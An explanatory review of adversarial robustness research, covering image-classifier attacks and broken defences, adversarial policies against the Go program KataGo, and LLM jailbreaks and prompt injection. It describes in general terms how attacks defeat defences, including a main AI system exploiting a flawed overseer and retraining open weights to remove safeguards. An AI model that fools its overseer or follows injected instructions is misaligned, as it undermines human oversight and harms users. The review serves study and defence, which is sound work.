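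One reasonable objection is that developers can keep training the overseer on new examples as people discover its mistakes, though this fails if the mistakes fool people too. Developers can also limit what the main system learns about the overseer. More capable systems might also turn out to be naturally robust, and FAR.AI accepted that today's weaknesses could be signs of incompetence. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solved" here means only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

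This argument supports research on robust overseers much more than research on $l_p$ norms. The main system can produce any output without starting from a given one, which is closer to the unrestricted setting. FAR.AI itself called $l_p$ perturbations "a limited threat model" and image classification a poor substitute for the systems it was worried about. It also preferred work on methods that stay safe when the overseer has flaws, because so many people had already worked on adversarial robustness with only modest results.

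In one respect, though, a budget makes more sense here than in computer security. A criminal has no reason to stay within $\varepsilon$, but the developer controls the training and can limit how far it moves the main system. The penalty that discourages gibberish does this, although it measures changes in the model's behaviour rather than in pixels.

### Defences that fooled their tests

Training can exploit a weak test in norm-bounded research too. Training a network against one attack can lower the measured loss by making the network robust, or by making that attack worse at finding inputs that still fool the network. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the true local worst-case loss and the loss that the attack finds. A fixed test can't reveal obscurity, because a robust model and an obscure one can get the same score.

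The group measured it by attacking published defences with SPSA, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs. It limited perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | Below 10% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry's group) | CIFAR-10 | 47% | Just under 47% |
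| Image processing without usable gradients | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random changes to the input | ImageNet | 36% | Below 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |

Published accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a defence, because the defences with the best reported scores lost almost all of it, while the one with a modest score kept nearly all of its accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine resisted attackers with full access to the model, but offered no proofs. Seven relied on what the group called obfuscated gradients, which left attackers without a useful gradient but did not remove the model's errors. The group broke six of the seven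 completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's developers had set for the attacker.

Each kind of obfuscation had its own remedy:

- **Missing or wrong gradients.** Some defences process the picture with a step that has no usable slope, such as rounding its values. The attacker runs the real defence to get the model's answer, but calculates the gradient as if a smooth step of similar effect had taken its place. If the processed picture is close to the original, the attacker can often act as if the step did nothing.
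- **Random gradients.** If the defence changes each picture at random, one gradient may mislead the attacker. The average over many random draws shows which change works in general.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** Some defences repeat a calculation so many times that the gradient becomes almost zero or enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, which avoids having to follow the gradient through all the repetitions.

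One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it was less robust than Mądry's network without the encoding, because it had been trained against a weaker attack. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the group could not disprove the claims made for them.

Athalye and colleagues also listed ways to tell that a test has gone wrong. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single large step, an attacker with full access to the model should beat one without it, and an attacker who can change the input without limit should always succeed. If any of these doesn't hold, the attack is probably faulty. Researchers could have run most of these checks with existing methods.

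Such mistakes continued for years. In his talk to alignment researchers, Carlini showed a recent defence from one of the top computer security conferences. It classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the paper's own attack *raised* accuracy to 100% on the demonstration sample. When Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, accuracy fell to 5%. He said he could usually tell within two days whether a defence of this kind worked, since anyone who can train a network can also compute the gradients needed to attack it.

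This record supports part of the case for a simple test problem. The precision of the setting alone didn't prevent experts from publishing false claims, but it let outsiders expose them quickly, which would be much harder with a vague promise of general reliability.

### Robust accuracy up to 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, made such errors less common by testing every defence with AutoAttack. The table gives some of the best results for CIFAR-10 at the standard $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

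| Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mądry's group, 2017 (20-step attack) | 45.8% |
| Leader in late 2020 | 65.87% |
| Best model of 2023 | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson's group, 2024 | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, the highest entry in a 2026 review | 75.28% |

The 2023 figure comes from a copy of the leaderboard in Carlini's *Initial Query*. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points in the three years to late 2020 and by fewer than 10 in the next four. Carlini, who had expected it to approach 90% by the time of his talk, called this a plateau after more than 9,000 papers. That is a little harsh, because the share of pictures that the best model got wrong under attack fell from 34.1% to 24.7% over those four years, a reduction of more than a quarter. But the 2023 model trained on 50 million synthetic pictures and Bartoldson's on far more, so much of this progress came from more data and computing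 power.

There is little sign of rapid progress since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 review of the leaderboard, covers 98 CIFAR-10 models for this budget, and the newest are from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still ranks Bartoldson's model first. The two sources disagree about which model leads, but the models they name share the same basic network design. Researchers may have published better results elsewhere, since the leaderboard includes only models that someone has submitted.

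Bunzel also compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones to see how much accuracy the robust models lose on unaltered images. The last column includes only models whose network design also had a published accuracy without adversarial training.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy on unaltered pictures | Average loss against the same design (points) |
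|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$ of 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $l_2$ of 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 91.8% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $l_\infty$ of 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $l_\infty$ of 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10 but a hundred categories, and both the loss of accuracy and the remaining vulnerability are much greater on it. The averages include old models. MeanSparse correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model of any design.

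Adversarial training gave real robustness within the perturbation budget, and later researchers improved on it, but nobody has come close to solving the problem even for 32-by-32-pixel images. Carlini advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that would require them to solve adversarial examples first. But in his 2021 slides, he wrote that he cared less about whether a defence was robust than about whether "we learn something new", and by that standard a broken defence can still be useful.

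### Robustness and general capability

If models became robust simply by becoming more capable, researchers would have less reason to work on robustness separately. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

For image models, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet. They ranked 63 adversarially trained models by capability and again by a robustness score, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are the same and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They counted anything below 40% as low.

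The correlation was 97.9% for ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult natural photographs, but −41.8% for accuracy under projected gradient descent with an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255. This is probably because ImageNet-A is a fixed set of images, whereas the attack computes new ones against each model. Language models showed a similar split between older, fixed collections of tricky text and newer attacks designed to make a model break its rules.

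Ren's negative correlation shows that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to small-perturbation robustness, but it doesn't show that greater capability makes a model less robust. Training with a larger perturbation budget tends to make a model more robust and less accurate, so a collection of models trained with different budgets can show a negative correlation even if each would benefit from more data or a larger network. Bartoldson's group found such benefits when they kept the budget the same.

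Ren and colleagues also collected common arguments for and against robustness research. They called all of them dubious, because each sounds plausible but has an equally plausible reply.

| For the research | Against the research |
|---|---|
| Robustness concerns extreme cases. Resistance to poison doesn't make a person more intelligent. | Robustness is a form of capability. A model that handles harder inputs has learned better. |
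| The problem will persist. Intelligent people still see optical illusions, and attackers improve along with defenders. | A superintelligent system would not fall for a tiny perturbation, so progress in AI will solve the problem. |
| Future AI agents may optimise against learned judges of human values, which must withstand the pressure. | Stopping malicious users is a distraction if nobody can control very advanced AI in the first place. |

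The correlations are most useful for the first pair. They favour the view that small-perturbation robustness and capability are different things, at least for the models that existed in 2024. They weaken the claim that progress solves the problem automatically, although they don't show what a far more capable system would do. They are irrelevant to the last pair, which depends on how people will build and use such systems.

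A low correlation with capability shows that a benchmark measures something else, but Ren and colleagues noted that this doesn't make it a good benchmark. A benchmark of errors that no attacker ever exploits and no camera ever produces would also measure something other than capability.

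## What carried over to other systems

Goodfellow compared the norm-bounded setting to the fruit fly, and much of what biologists learned from fruit flies also held for other animals. Even if the setting described no real attacker, it would have been worth studying as long as its findings held for systems that do other jobs and fail in other ways. Researchers have since studied game-playing programs, language models and networks retrained for new tasks, and only some of the findings held.

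### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The best programs play far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses these to explore possible continuations before each move. More exploration, measured in "visits", makes the program stronger.

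KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang's group trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could get the KataGo network's evaluation of any position but had no access to its weights, and during a game it could only make legal moves.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Adding a simple rule against early passing stopped this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. The group then trained another adversary against KataGo with the new rule. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows the ring attack's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

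| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The test at that level had only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere between about 57% and 84%, but even this much search clearly doesn't remove the weakness.

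The adversary is a weak Go player that loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A Go expert on the research team then learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo is superhuman on average but unreliable in the worst case, and its weakness doesn't involve perturbations or norms. This weakness counts against one of the arguments that Ren and colleagues collected, that sufficiently capable systems will stop making such mistakes. It doesn't refute the argument, because KataGo excels at one game and has no general intelligence. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

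In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from positions with a ring. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training an adversary to beat KataGo and then training KataGo to resist the adversary's strategy. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

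| Defence | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Trick involving two sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
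| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection, as the 4% figure shows, but none stopped every new adversary. The successful ring attacks differed mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People handle all these variants about equally easily, so the programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings but not the danger that rings pose in general.

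Image defences had failed in much the same way. Training against a fixed attack worked well and took fairly little computing power, but an attacker who adapted to the defence could usually succeed again. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of varied attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

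These findings came only partly from small-perturbation research. Adversarial examples inspired Wang's group, and adversarial training was the obvious defence to try. But game theorists already had a term, exploitability, for how much the best possible opponent could gain against a given player beyond the result of perfect play. The attack also drew more on KataGo's own training method than on the image literature, and it did not use gradients of KataGo's network.

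A small experiment in another game also found a difference between average and worst-case performance. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic that were closely matched when they played each other. Against an opponent trained to exploit them, their results were 28 points apart. Each program was trained only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

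### Patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many adversarial errors come from patterns the network has correctly learned. Ordinary pictures contain patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label, and an attacker can change them with a small perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier thought of adversarial examples as rare pockets of error, and Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed excessive linearity.

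The paper defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if it still points to the right label after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

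For example, suppose the weighted sum of pixel values in the first section's linear classifier is a feature with a usefulness of 0.5. The attacker's small changes lower $y f(x)$ by 0.96, so its worst-case average is −0.46, and the feature now points to the wrong label. Ordinary training doesn't discourage such a feature, because it improves accuracy on unaltered pictures.

To test whether real datasets contain useful but non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues gave every training picture a new label at random. They then added a small perturbation to each one that made an ordinary network choose that label. About nine in ten of the resulting CIFAR-10 pictures look mislabelled to a person. The group trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

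A second version gave all pictures of one class the same new label, so every dog might be labelled "frog". A network that learned from what people see would call unaltered dogs frogs and score close to zero.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Test accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
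| Perturbed, with one new label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Networks trained on the perturbed, mislabelled pictures scored above the 10% expected from random guessing on CIFAR-10, so they must have learned real information about the classes from perturbations that look meaningless to people. This also helps explain why an attack on one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar pictures tend to pick up the same hidden patterns. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

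The group also tried to remove the hidden patterns. They started from unrelated pictures and altered each one until an adversarially trained network's internal features for it matched those for a given training picture. A network trained normally on the results was somewhat robust, although its own training included no attacks.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced these experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* but found a limit to the last result. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a network trained in the ordinary way on the cleaned-up pictures kept only 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They concluded that the pictures still contained non-robust features.

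Crawford and colleagues also found adversarial examples, which they call "bugs", that don't depend on useful patterns. To look for them, they test each adversarial example on four more networks that differ from the first only in their random starting weights. If it barely affects those four, the error probably comes from the first network's weights and not from the data. They also made bugs deliberately and applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. About 86% of the bugs went back to their original label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the time.

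Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks that used very small perturbations, while attacks with larger perturbations mostly changed useful patterns. The isolated pockets that Szegedy described and the hidden patterns that Ilyas described therefore both seem to exist, which Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for in 2019.

Their theory also shows why robustness can cost accuracy. In a simplified problem with two bell-shaped classes, an ordinary classifier divides the difference between the class averages in each direction by the variance $s$ in that direction. A direction with very little variance therefore gets a large weight even if the class averages are close together, and a small change in that direction is enough to mislead the classifier. For small enough $l_2$ budgets, robust training acts as though the variance were

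$$s_{\text{robust}} = \frac{s}{2} + a + \sqrt{a s + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $a$ is larger for larger budgets. If $a = 0.1$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The classifier's weight on the first direction falls by 16% and its weight on the second by 93%. It becomes harder to attack because it largely ignores the second direction, but that direction contained useful information.

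These findings matter to people who try to explain a network's decisions. An explanation that shows only ears and tails looks sensible, but it is incomplete if the network also relies on patterns that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that explanations can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people unless researchers change how they train it.

### Robust networks as a starting point

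If adversarial training makes networks rely more on what people see, it might help with tasks that involve no attacker. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues tested this for transfer learning, in which developers adapt a network trained on one large dataset to another task. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 12 other image collections. They adapted the networks in two ways, by training only a new final layer, which takes less computation, and by retraining the whole network.

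| New task | Final layer only: ordinary | Final layer only: robust | Whole network: ordinary | Whole network: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Types of aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Types of food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Breeds of pet | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

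With only the final layer retrained, the robust networks scored higher than ordinary ones on all 12 tasks, though by at most 0.2 points on three of them. The two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the average gain. Retraining the whole network, which usually gives better results, reduced the average advantage to less than one point. The best robust networks were also better starting points than ordinary ones for finding and outlining objects in pictures.

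The robust networks' advantage is surprising because they were less accurate on ImageNet itself, and ImageNet accuracy usually predicts how well a network adapts to new tasks. Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each help separately. Among networks trained with the same large perturbation budget, the more accurate ones adapted better.

A developer still has to choose the budget for each new task. The best $l_2$ budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other tasks, possibly because small budgets preserve the fine details that distinguish similar aircraft or birds. After all the pictures were shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, which removed much of that detail, the tasks responded to the budget much more similarly.

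Taori and colleagues had found that adversarial training gave almost no benefit on new ImageNet photographs, but they tested each network as it was, while Salman's group trained at least a new final layer on examples of the new task. Adversarial training may produce internal features that are useful once a new layer is trained to combine them, even if the original classifier is less accurate.

### From pixels to words

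Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini and colleagues found that existing attacks on text were too weak to test this training properly, and conjectured that stronger ones would defeat it. Later that year, Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture by using a program to optimise jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around safety training.

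Several tools from image research were also useful for language models. Researchers still use gradients to search for harmful inputs, but the search is harder because text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount as they can a pixel's brightness. Two position papers from early 2025 reported that skilled people still found worse failures than automatic attacks did: *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025).

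Developers also use adversarial training, either on attacks that have already worked or on small changes to a model's continuous internal values. Proofs of robustness, which set a lower limit on how robust a model is, carried over in a limited form. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives such limits for language models. Schwinn and colleagues point out that the gap between these lower limits and the upper limits set by attacks was already wide for image classifiers, and that the size of language models and the complexity of language widen it.

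Researchers also carried adaptive evaluation over to other systems, but many developers again tested their defences only against fixed or weak attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers had reported almost no successful attacks in the original tests.

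Most of the assumptions that made the image problem tidy no longer hold.

| | Norm-bounded image research | Research on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A wrong label | Harmful output, which people may judge differently |
| What the attacker may submit | A given picture with a small change | Usually any text |
| What the attacker can inspect | Usually the whole model | Often only a commercial service's answers |
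| Whether the target stays the same | Yes | Not if the company updates it |
| Who scores the result | A program that compares labels | Usually another language model |

Research on language models dropped the norm limit because it was no longer needed. In tests of image classifiers, the limit ensures that the attacker has not simply replaced a picture of a cat with one of a dog, which should change the classifier's answer. A language model should never give certain dangerous instructions, whatever the request looks like, so the input doesn't have to stay close to an original. Researchers still have to judge whether the output is harmful, and there is no simple formula for doing so.

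Using a language model as the judge creates a problem much like the one with perceptual distances. The judge may be easy to fool. A developer could also build the same judge into the defence and block every answer it flags as harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score by definition, even if it let through harmful answers that the judge failed to flag.

One check for a faulty test is that an attack without limits should always succeed. This check has also become less useful, because automatic attacks on language models sometimes fail even with no limit on the input. A tester can't tell from the failure alone whether the model is robust or the attack is poor.

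When a company publishes a model's weights, attackers can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Image researchers never included retraining in their threat models, because an attacker who could retrain a classifier could trivially make it wrong. Retraining is a realistic threat when a model has a dangerous capability, because the attacker wants the model's help and doesn't mind damaging its other abilities.

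### Precise problems or real ones

Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, see little hope of solving a larger problem that nobody can define if ten years of work did not solve a small, exactly defined one. They recommend that each paper state whether it aims at security or scientific understanding. Security papers should study real systems, where showing that a serious attack is possible can be valuable even if "harm" has no exact definition. Papers that aim at scientific understanding should study a formal sub-problem, as norm-bounded research did.

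They also report the opposite view, that the new problems are messy because researchers are finally working on real threats. Researchers could easily have set a limit for text equivalent to the $l_p$ limit, such as letting the attacker add only a few words, but most chose not to. On this view, the field has followed the advice Gilmer and colleagues gave in 2018.

Rando and colleagues reply that without a reliable measurement, nobody can tell whether work on the real problem is succeeding. Newer models do seem harder to attack, but this may be because they behave better on average, not in the worst case. They have a similar worry about the layers of filters that companies build around their models. These probably protect users, but they are complex and secret, which makes careful outside testing difficult.

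Schwinn and colleagues share much of this diagnosis but blame researchers on the old problem for chasing higher benchmark numbers without testing their defences properly. They propose measuring each kind of harm separately, because a single score may mix a model's resistance to attack with its developer's policy. For instance, some models will copy existing text even when nobody attacks them, so counting copied text as a security failure is a poor measure of robustness. They also want academics to work on openly available models, which others can retest later. They promised to revisit their position after a year or more.

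The history of norm-bounded research supports only part of each proposal. Exact limits on perturbation size made false claims easier to expose, but they also made the problem so convenient that researchers kept using it in security papers long after others had questioned its relevance to security. The same could happen with a new formal problem for language models unless researchers say in advance what they expect to learn from it.

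Prompt injection is one problem that is both realistic and measurable. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI assistant will read, hoping the assistant will follow them. Researchers can give the assistant a simulated email account and check whether it sends a message its user never asked for. This test is as exact as checking for a wrong label or a lost game of Go, and it needs no norm limit. However, realistic simulations are expensive to build, and in early 2025 few openly available models were good at using tools such as email.

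A success rate after ten attempts doesn't distinguish a model that fails on the first attempt from one that fails only on the tenth. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead measured how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 50% success rate. In one family of models, a gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest, while a much simpler attack needed only 2.8 times as much. Against the largest model, the simpler attack needed about one-eighteenth of the computation that the gradient-based attack did, and it also succeeded more often within ten attempts.

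An attacker who cared about cost would therefore have no reason to calculate gradients, as Apruzzese and colleagues had observed about phishing. The models in this comparison were small, with at most 7 billion weights, and another language model judged the results. The measurements also leave out the attacker's own time, as did those Apruzzese's group reviewed.
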